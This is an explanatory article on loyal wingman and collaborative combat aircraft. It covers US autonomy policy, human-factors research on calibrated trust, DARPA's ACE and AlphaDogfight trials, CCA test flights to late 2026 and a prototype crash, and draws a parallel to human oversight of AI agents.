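# Loyal Wingman Aircraft and Calibrated Trust Between Humans and AI

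## What is a loyal wingman, and what is calibrated trust?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed one and carries out the pilot's orders with some autonomy. The name comes from the fighter pair, in which the wingman follows and covers the lead pilot. In a loyal wingman, software replaces the second pilot. The US armed services call their versions collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. The lead pilot directs them from the crewed aircraft. Loyal wingmen let an air force put more sensors and missiles in the air for each trained pilot, and send aircraft where it would rather not send a person.

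The lead pilot also has her own fighter to fly, so she cannot watch the wingman all the time and has to rely heavily on software that is usually right. How much she should rely on it, and when, is a question about trust. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) were studying that question with autopilots and alarms long before anyone built a loyal wingman.

### An example mission

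In an invented but ordinary case, a lead pilot with one wingman is protecting a tanker aircraft. She wants to know what is coming from the north, so she uses a touchscreen to mark a block of airspace forty miles ahead and orders the wingman to search it while staying clear of a known missile battery. Without further instructions, the wingman's software works out the route, the height, the speed, how to keep out of her way, and when to switch on the radar, which would give away the wingman's position.

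A few minutes later two contacts appear. The software compares their speed, behaviour and radar returns with stored examples, labels both as hostile fighters and sends the labels to her display. She has perhaps twenty seconds to check the labels against her own sensors, ask a controller, or accept them without checking. If she is satisfied, she designates one contact as a target and authorises a shot. The wingman then manoeuvres into position and releases the missile.

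If enemy jamming cuts the radio link, the wingman follows instructions that the mission planners loaded before take-off. For example, it might try another frequency, then fly to a holding point, then go home if contact does not return. The planners have to guess the right fallback in advance. A jet that turns for home at the first interference is of little use when jamming is common, but one that continues alone for too long may be acting on outdated orders.

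Two layers of software control a loyal wingman. The flight autopilot adjusts the control surfaces and throttle many times a second to reach a commanded heading, height and speed without stalling or overstressing the airframe. Mission autonomy plans how to carry out the task. It turns an order such as "search that block" into a route and a radar plan, and sends headings and speeds to the autopilot. The autopilot can fly a route flawlessly even when mission autonomy has chosen the wrong place to search. A pilot who has watched a wingman hold perfect formation for an hour has therefore learned a lot about its autopilot, but little about whether its mission autonomy can tell a hostile fighter from a friendly one.

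### The programs in December 2026

The US Air Force ordered its first two designs into production in June 2026, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. General Atomics, a long-established drone maker, builds the FQ-42A, and Anduril, a younger defence company, builds the FQ-44A. The service pays for mission autonomy under separate contracts, which D'Urso (2026) describes in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. Reports differ on how many software firms are still competing. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counted six selected companies, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports that the competition continues with "three other firms"; the two counts may refer to different stages of it. Because the software is bought separately,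 an airframe that a pilot knows well could one day carry another company's mission software, and her experience with the old software would be weak evidence about the new.

On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink named the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury and announced a new production goal, according to Stassis (2026) in *Vengeance and Fury*. The Air Force now wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, more than it had recently planned, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans*. It separately wants 500 new drones to succeed its remotely piloted MQ-9s. Ryan (2026) notes in *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* that the CCAs are to take on missions that crewed fighters now fly. General Atomics has since brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build faster, Trevithick (2026) reported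 in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*.

The 500 planned aircraft should start entering service around the end of the decade, so no squadron has years of routine flying with them to learn from. Most of what researchers know about pilots and wingmen comes from simulators, test flights and exercises.

Loyal wingman projects in other countries are at various stages. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with Australia's air force, the Turkish company Baykar builds the Kızılelma, and China paraded several uncrewed combat jets in Beijing in September 2025. Germany, Russia, South Korea and India also have projects.

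### Human judgment over weapons

In the example the lead pilot authorised the shot, but US policy does not always require that. The policy is set out in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those on remotely operated platforms. Its central requirement is that designers build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, lists further requirements in its release on the directive. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must first have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

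"Human judgment" here means that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research office, explained in a March paper. Once that person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon, they may let it operate on its own. The phrase does not require manual control, or even a human in the loop. The same office points out in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

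*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security essay, describes the directive's categories, which differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can intervene. The wingman in the example worked as a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot picked the contact.

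The boundary is not entirely firm. One of the directive's examples of a specific target group is a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so a lead pilot could select four fighters at once and leave the order of attack to the wingman. Just Security's essay describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The same problem could arise with fighters, which scatter much faster than tanks.

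Policy can also give a weapon less autonomy than its software allows. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Two wingmen with identical software could therefore fall into different categories because their air forces gave them different permissions. Under the directive, an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons that loses its radio link must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

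"Appropriate" deliberately has no agreed meaning. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The requirements described here come from the 2023 edition and may have changed since.

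None of these rules can ensure that the judgment is good. A pilot who approves every target the software proposes has still formally selected each one. Whether her approval adds anything depends on how much she trusts the labels on her screen and whether they are reliable enough to justify that trust.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because the lead pilot would not need trust if she could verify every label instantly and effortlessly, and it would hardly matter whether she trusted a label if nothing depended on it.

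Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the machine or accepting its output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A pilot with a missile coming at her may accept a label she doubts because she has no time to check it. Another may fully trust the labels and still confirm each one by other means because her orders require it. A researcher who only counts how often pilots accept the machine's output will therefore misjudge how much both pilots trust it.

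Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in each kind of situation. Overtrust exceeds the machine's reliability and leads people to miss its errors. Distrust falls below it and leads people to check the machine needlessly or leave a useful one switched off. More trust is therefore not always better, since an air force that persuades its pilots to trust a mediocre wingman makes them more likely to miss its errors.

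Lee and See also describe three bases for trust: performance (what the machine does and how well it has done it), process (how it works and whether its method suits the task), and purpose (what its designers built it for). A pilot who has flown thirty sorties with a wingman has evidence about its performance. If she also knows that the software identifies aircraft mainly from their radar returns, she can predict trouble under jamming before she encounters it.

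The usual terms for behaviour come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, because operators start to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how this affects the people still working in it. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, but there are exceptions, for the same reason that people's reliance on automation doesn't always match their trust in it.

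The phrase "in each kind of situation" matters in the definition of calibrated trust because trust that is right on average can be wrong in every situation. Suppose a wingman labels 100 contacts as hostile or friendly. Eighty appear in clear conditions, and the software labels all of them correctly. Twenty appear under jamming, and it labels ten correctly, which is no better than a coin toss. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. A pilot who knows only that figure and puts 90% confidence in every label trusts the software too little in clear conditions, where it is always right, and too much under jamming, where it is right half the time.

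The mistake makes her likely to miss errors she had time to catch. Say she can check 20 of the 100 labels, and that a check always exposes an error. If she spreads her checks evenly, as her uniform trust suggests, she can expect to catch two of the ten errors. If she uses them all on the jammed contacts, she catches all ten with the same amount of work and without having to change her average level of trust.

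She lacked what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the machine's capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment, rather than to the whole machine all the time. A pilot's trust is specific if she trusts the flight autopilot more than the mission autonomy, or trusts the labels less once the jamming starts. The White House memorandum also defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", so a single percentage for a wingman leaves out the conditions, which are the part of the definition the pilot most needs.

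### The likeness to AI oversight

People who oversee AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input) face a similar decision. An agent might rewrite part of a company's payment software in ten minutes. The programmer in charge is able to judge the work, but reading all of it would take her a day. Most of it will be fine, but one bad line might expose every customer's card number. Like the lead pilot, she is skilled and works with a machine that is faster than she is and mostly reliable, but whose rare errors can do serious harm.

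The two are alike more in the human's job than in the software. The Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, updated in April 2026. The dispute was partly about reliability. Anthropic would not allow its AI model, Claude, to be used in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier systems were not yet reliable enough for that.

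Rare errors also make trust hard to calibrate, whether in a cockpit or at a desk. If a wingman's software mislabels one contact in a thousand and a pilot sees twenty contacts a flight, the software will make one error every fifty flights on average. The pilot may never see enough errors to learn which situations produce them.

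## What did DARPA's air-combat experiments test?

In May 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program to teach software to dogfight, which means to fight another aircraft close enough to see it. The agency did not expect many dogfights in future wars. As it explained in *Training AI to win a dogfight* (2019), it wanted pilots to see software cope with a hard fight, so that they would leave the manoeuvring to uncrewed aircraft and concentrate on the wider battle.

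Dogfighting was a convenient test because it has a clear objective and a measurable result, and the physics of flight limits what either aircraft can do. Fighter pilots also learn it soon after they can take off, navigate and land. The software would follow a similar course, starting with simple one-against-one fights. ACE's manager, Dan Javorsek, said the fights would get harder only after pilots were confident that the software could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors".

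DARPA's program page, *ACE*, describes a division of labour much like that between a lead pilot and a wingman. The human would choose the strategy, targets and weapons, and the software would work out the manoeuvres.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before the main program, DARPA held a competition to test whether software could learn to dogfight. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams started in September 2019 and met for the finals on August 18–20, 2020.

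The simulated F-16s had no bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that reached 3,000 feet from its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the scoring rule. At a distance of d feet, between 500 and 3,000, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

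One second of good aim therefore did one unit of damage at 500 feet, half a unit at 1,750 feet, and none at 3,000 feet.

Both finalists used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The agent observes the fight, moves the controls and receives a numerical reward, and over many fights it shifts towards the actions that earned more. An untrained agent almost never holds its opponent in the cone, so at first it gets almost no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as pointing the nose at the opponent or getting behind it, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three fighting styles and a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

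The winner was Falco, an agent from the small company Heron Systems. Aviation Week reported that Heron trained it for about five weeks, over billions of simulated dogfights, against a league of 102 other agents. At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents had struggled just to fly the aircraft. Nine months later, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final and then fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights, mostly with head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

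In the last fight, Banger tried something new and took Falco down to the minimum altitude. Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, thought Banger was trying to exploit an old weakness. Heron's agents had once flown below that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had fixed the fault before the finals.

### Why 5–0 says little about trust

The simulator gave Falco and the other agents the precise position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Banger's headset showed him similar information, but a person can't use such exact numbers to keep a tiny cone on a fast-moving target. In a real fight, each side would have to estimate the other's position, and Falco would aim less accurately.

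The simulation also carried no physical risk. Banger sat in a chair and did not feel the g-forces of a real turning fight. In training, US fighter pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots from close to head-on. Javorsek said that both aircraft "routinely" broke those limits in the simulator. Banger said that his training had made him reluctant to fly where he might hit something, and that the AI could exploit this. Some of Falco's advantage therefore came from ignoring the risk of collision, which any wingman flying beside a crewed jet has to take into account.

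Five fights are also a very small sample. An agent that won only 55% of such fights would still win all five about one time in twenty. A win may also depend on quirks of the simulator. After the match, Javorsek warned that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact", Verdict reported. Pope and colleagues had found a similar problem when they ran an identical agent on a different type of graphics processor and its outputs changed by about one part in a million. The agent acted fifty times a second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. To remedy this, the team trained the agent on rounded numbers.

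The match's main limitation, which a perfect simulator would not have fixed, was that Banger fought against Falco and never had to rely on it. He never gave it a task, checked its work or decided whether to take control back. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* points out that there were also no friendly aircraft to protect, and no missiles or radar. The match measured how well Falco could fight under one set of conditions, which is only part of what a lead pilot needs to know.

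Banger expressed trust in one skill, for which he had just seen good evidence. He said it would be dishonest to claim he didn't trust the AI's fine control and aim, and that he would love to have an autonomous aircraft fire the head-on gunshot for him.

### From the simulator to a real jet

DARPA next made the simulated fights more realistic. By early 2021, pairs of F-16s were using guns and missiles against a single enemy, so the agents had to avoid hitting their partners, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. By then Javorsek was most concerned about the move to real aircraft, where he said earlier combat software had often failed because it relied on quirks of the simulation.

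DARPA had planned to fly small drones first but went straight to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, which made the move from simulation to live flight easier. A Lockheed Martin engineer explained in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that an agent could send the jet commands as if it were still flying the simulated model. Software from Johns Hopkins APL connected each team's agent to the jet and supplied the simulated weapons.

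Each agent went through a software simulation and then one with real hardware before it flew, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The developers also had to teach the agents not to break the aircraft. Javorsek's successor, Ryan Hefron, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the earlier simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe.

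The first flights took place in December 2022 against simulated opponents. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost every day of testing, so a test pilot who formed an opinion of an agent one day could be flying with a different version the next. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights by September 2023.

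That September the X-62A dogfought a crewed F-16. The aircraft flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Hefron declined to say who won, citing classification. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, as saying in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not make clear whether he meant the flights or the simulations.

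### Limits and safety pilots

The team trained and tested the agents to stay within the aircraft's flight limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow the combat training rules that Falco and Banger had ignored. The agents could fire their simulated weapons only inside permitted zones and with a clear line of fire. The X-62A also carried "safety trips", code meant to stop dangerous or forbidden actions. Safety pilots in the cockpit had a switch that could disengage the AI whatever it was doing. Kohler writes that they never had to use it during the dogfights. An official in DARPA's video said that the agents had not broken any training rules.

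This is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole was safe over a small number of carefully planned flights. It is weaker evidence that the agents alone were safe, because the safety trips and the build-up from easy manoeuvres to hard ones also kept the jets apart. It also doesn't show that a safety pilot could have prevented a collision at the last moment. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Kendall put a very good pilot's reaction time at a few tenths of a second, which would leave little time to notice a bad command, take over and turn away.

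Engineers can test protective limits separately from the agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on a different protective system, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot tried to push the jet past its limits, and the system passed all 14 test points. That result gives pilots reason to trust the limits, but not an agent's tactics.

Certifying the agents is harder. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for systems on which safe flight depends. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A on May 2, 2024, while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The ride was a public show of confidence in the AI, but Kendall was also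 trusting the safety pilot and the protective limits.

### Increasing trust and calibrating it

DARPA says that ACE "seeks to increase trust in combat autonomy" and will "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" that trust. Increasing trust is consistent with calibrating it as long as pilots trust the software too little, and at the start many probably did. Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist collaborative combat aircraft unless they were fully satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with. If a pilot expects an agent to hit the ground in half its fights and it never does, showing her the record both raises and calibrates her trust.

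The goals of increasing trust and calibrating it conflict when a pilot trusts the software more than it deserves, even if only in some situations. Suppose an agent chooses well in 98% of dogfights but in only 70% of long-range fights, where it has to interpret uncertain radar contacts. A pilot who has watched only dogfights expects it to choose well 95% of the time in both. To calibrate her trust, an instructor would have to raise it by 3 points for dogfights and lower it by 25 points for long-range fights, where trusting the agent too much could get her killed. An instructor whose job was to increase trust would have no reason to make the second correction.

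ACE ran this risk because DARPA wanted pilots to learn to trust software in close-range dogfights before relying on it at long range. But the skill that beat Banger was precise aim with perfect information, which is poor evidence that an agent can tell friend from foe on a jammed radar. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible for ACE, acknowledged the difference in 2020, when he said that dogfighting was "a closed-world problem" that AI could learn well, while battle management was still a long way off for machines.

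Javorsek said in 2021 that a major metric for ACE was time per disengagement, or how long a pilot lets the software fly before taking over. His team was recording it in instrumented L-29 jets. This time can increase because the software flies well or because the pilot has stopped checking it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when the software made mistakes and whether the pilot caught them.

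Javorsek's original rule, that the fights would get harder once pilots were confident, has a similar weakness, because a good demonstration can make pilots more confident even if the software hasn't improved. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he said the goal of the 2020 trials was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". He said elsewhere that convincing even a couple of pilots that Falco was making smart decisions would count as success. If the goal is calibration, it is also a success when a pilot learns where the agent fails and trusts it less in those situations.

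The Test Pilot School hosted a trust event in simulators in January 2023, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. Kohler's account of the dogfights covers safety but gives no figures on how well pilots' trust matched the agents' performance.

### After ACE

Valpiani told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the X-62A's agents still had "perfect" information when they flew a real jet, because simulations replaced live sensors. Later flights have begun to remove that advantage and to move from dogfights to combat beyond visual range, where pilots know their opponents mainly through sensors and data links.

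The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent on a Gripen E fighter, with a safety pilot aboard, three times between May 28 and June 3, 2025. According to Saab's announcement that June, Centaur manoeuvred the jet for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. ACE's safety pilots mainly had to decide whether to let the software keep flying, while the Gripen E pilot also had to decide whether to act on its cues to fire.

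The X-62A has continued to fly. Army Recognition reported that in February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had used the aircraft to practise evading missiles. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported that an agent had intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights, using data from an operational sensor. This is an advance on giving the agent perfect information, but intercepting a target is a narrower task than fighting an opponent who is trying to deceive the sensor.

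DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), focuses on fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. DARPA's *AIR* lists what the earlier research had avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements and deception. AIR uses ordinary Air Force F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which gives the pilot a switch for handing control to an AI agent and taking it back. According to ExecutiveGov, the modified jets began airworthiness flights in June 2026 and flew under AI control in July. On the first AI-controlled flight, the pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. DARPA (2026) announced the flight on July 16 and quoted Valpiani, by then AIR's manager, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

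The VENOM agents use the same sensors as other F-16s and have to act on the same incomplete knowledge as a human pilot. They are to start with dogfights, move on to combat beyond visual range, and then fight two against two and four against four, with electronic warfare added at some point. In August 2026, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Valpiani's successor, Patrick Highland, still described multi-aircraft flights as the next stage. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights but had yet to move on to combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. When AIR ends, DARPA plans to pass its agents to the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft program.

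## What have trials of collaborative combat aircraft shown so far?

Two prototype aircraft that may one day carry DARPA's agents first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in the autumn. Since then, both types have flown beside crewed fighters and fired missiles, an F-22 pilot has commanded one of them, and a YFQ-42A has crashed.

Most of the public information about these trials comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers, who describe what the aircraft did but give little detail about the people directing them. A successful demonstration does not measure trust, because it is usually a single success, and a pilot who distrusted the aircraft throughout could have achieved it by following the test plan.

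### Orders from the cockpit

The trial closest to a lead pilot's job took place in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot issued what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives". The wingman's own software carried them out, flying "dynamic" manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. The F-22 is the most relevant fighter to test because the Air Force plans to pair its first CCAs only with it.

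The Air Force did not list the directives, but earlier trials with a stand-in aircraft suggest what they were like. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that on October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot over a Nevada range used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. Army Recognition reported that in another flight pairing an F-22 with an MQ-20, from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the tasks included flying to waypoints, flying a combat air patrol and engaging an airborne threat. A combat air patrol means guarding a block of sky against enemy aircraft. The pilot orders the patrol, and the software controls the drone's turns, speed and height.

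If the October 2026 directives were of this kind, the flight showed that a CCA could receive an order from a fighter's cockpit and carry it out sensibly. That is an advance, because the link and the software had previously worked together only in ground tests and on the aircraft without a fighter in command. But the flight involved only one wingman, and because the combat was simulated, a poor decision about where to patrol would have put the pilot at little risk. Her willingness to leave that decision to the software is therefore weak evidence of what she would do with real missiles in the air.

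Other flights tested the mission autonomy without a fighter pilot in charge. In February 2026, a YFQ-42A running Collins Aerospace software carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours, Military Times (2026) reported. A ground operator can watch the drone the whole time, but a lead pilot must also fly her own jet. The flight was therefore a better test of how long the software could keep working than of whether a busy pilot could depend on it.

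In November, Shield AI, the other company writing mission autonomy for these aircraft, used its Hivemind software to fly several CCAs in formation and run tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described both as firsts. A lead pilot will most need the software's judgment beyond visual range, because she can't look out of the canopy and check. To learn from such a flight how far to trust Hivemind, she would need to know how many times it ran each tactic, what the opponents did to confuse it, and how often it chose wrongly.

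### Flying beside crewed fighters

An F-35A flew in formation with a YFQ-44A in July 2026, and by September General Atomics' aircraft had flown alongside an F-35A and an F-15E. D'Urso notes that the crewed fighters did not control the drones on these flights. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) likewise described real teaming trials as still to come.

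The fighter pilots on those flights relied on the drones only to avoid a collision. Safety in the air was the condition that Mark Kelly expected fighter pilots to set, and a collision, unlike a loss in the simulated combat, could kill the pilot. Formation flights are therefore some of the best evidence so far about trust when something is at stake.

Planned formation flights test a fairly easy case, however, because both aircraft follow a route agreed beforehand. In a fight, the lead pilot may turn hard without warning while the radio link is jammed, and the wingman has to keep clear using her last known position. A pilot who has flown ten calm formations with a drone has good reason to expect an eleventh to go well, but much less reason to stop worrying about where the drone is when she breaks away from a missile.

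Both types also went to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July, where the Air Force practised operating them away from their usual base. The service said they flew several sorties and "integrated with manned platforms in the local airspace", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). (ACE here stands for Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan to scatter aircraft among many airfields, not DARPA's program.) This could mean that the aircraft cooperated closely or only that they kept to their assigned heights, and pilots would learn very different things from each.

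Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has also flown with a US F-15EX fighter during Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise held every two years (The Aviationist, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, 2026). A pilot who flies with an ally's wingman may have had no part in its testing and may know little about how its software works. She would then have little knowledge of its process, one of Lee and See's three bases for trust, and would have to rely on its record and the word of the air force that owns it.

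### Missiles and known targets

The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The YFQ-42A fired one in November over the Navy's China Lake range, in the same desert, and the Air Force announced it on November 30. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the missile was live and the target was digital, existing only as data. The YFQ-44A's target in July was also digital.

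The Air Force worked up to the firings in steps. The YFQ-42A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check how it handled with the extra weight and whether aircraft and missile exchanged data properly. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that these flights were also meant to ensure that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". A pilot who authorises a shot needs that assurance, but whether she is right to authorise it depends on whether the label on her screen is correct. A digital target on a closed range hardly tests the label, because the testers put the target there and know what it is.

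Australia went further by firing at a real target. Boeing announced that an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025. A Super Hornet fighter flying with the MQ-28 tracked the target, all the aircraft shared the data, and the MQ-28 moved into position to fire. An operator authorised the shot from a third aircraft, an E-7A Wedgetail, which carries a large radar and a team of operators who manage the battle. That operator had time and colleagues that the pilot of a single-seat fighter wouldn't have. The trial is therefore good evidence that the arrangement can work, but weaker evidence that it would work if a lead pilot had to approve the shot alone. Turkey's Kızılelma has also shot down a target with a radar-guided missile.

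Even a long run of such successes could not show whether pilots trusted the labels too much. Suppose an air force stages twenty shots, and the software correctly labels the target as hostile each time. A pilot who checks every label carefully and a pilot who checks none will both approve all twenty. If the software instead mislabelled a friendly aircraft as hostile in three of the twenty, the careful pilot would refuse most of those three, while the other would approve them all. Demonstrations rarely include mislabelled targets, since their purpose is to show that the aircraft works.

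### The crash of April 6, 2026

At about 1 p.m. on April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. No one was hurt. The company suspended flights the same day, and a spokesman said in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended".

The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the accident together and traced it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), which also confirmed that the aircraft was a total loss. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by May 21, a little over six weeks after the crash.

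The centre of gravity is the point on which the aircraft balances. If it is further back than the autopilot has calculated, a given movement of the control surfaces will raise the nose more than predicted. Such an error matters especially for the YFQ-42A because its "non-linear inversion" autopilot works backwards from the desired motion, using a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, those movements will also be wrong. General Atomics did not explain what caused the miscalculation or what the aircraft did in its last seconds.

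General Atomics' president, David Alexander, gave some of the background to the YFQ-42 mishap in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, on drones that cruise for many hours and seldom manoeuvre hard. A fighter needs an autopilot that can make tight turns without overstressing the airframe, so the company designed a new one. "We've only got like 43 flights on that autopilot," Alexander said.

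Forty-three flights are too few to show that an autopilot is safe. One that crashed on average once in every twenty flights would still have about a one-in-nine chance of completing 43 without a crash. A pilot who trusted the YFQ-42A because of General Atomics' long record with the Predator and Reaper drones would have been relying on the record of a different autopilot. Her trust would have lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because she would have been trusting the manufacturer as a whole on evidence about one of its products.

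The fault behind the YFQ-42A crash, a weight miscalculation, lay in the flight autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that Shield AI and Collins write the mission autonomy separately. The crash is therefore little evidence of whether the mission software can plan a search or tell a hostile fighter from a friendly one. A pilot who responded to the crash by double-checking every target label would be checking software that didn't cause it. She would have better reason to keep more distance from a YFQ-42A when its weight or balance has just changed, at least until the repaired autopilot has flown more.

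Firing a missile suddenly changes the aircraft's load, since an AIM-120 weighs roughly 350 pounds. The November shot from the YFQ-42A's internal bay therefore also tested how the repaired autopilot handles such a change, though only once.

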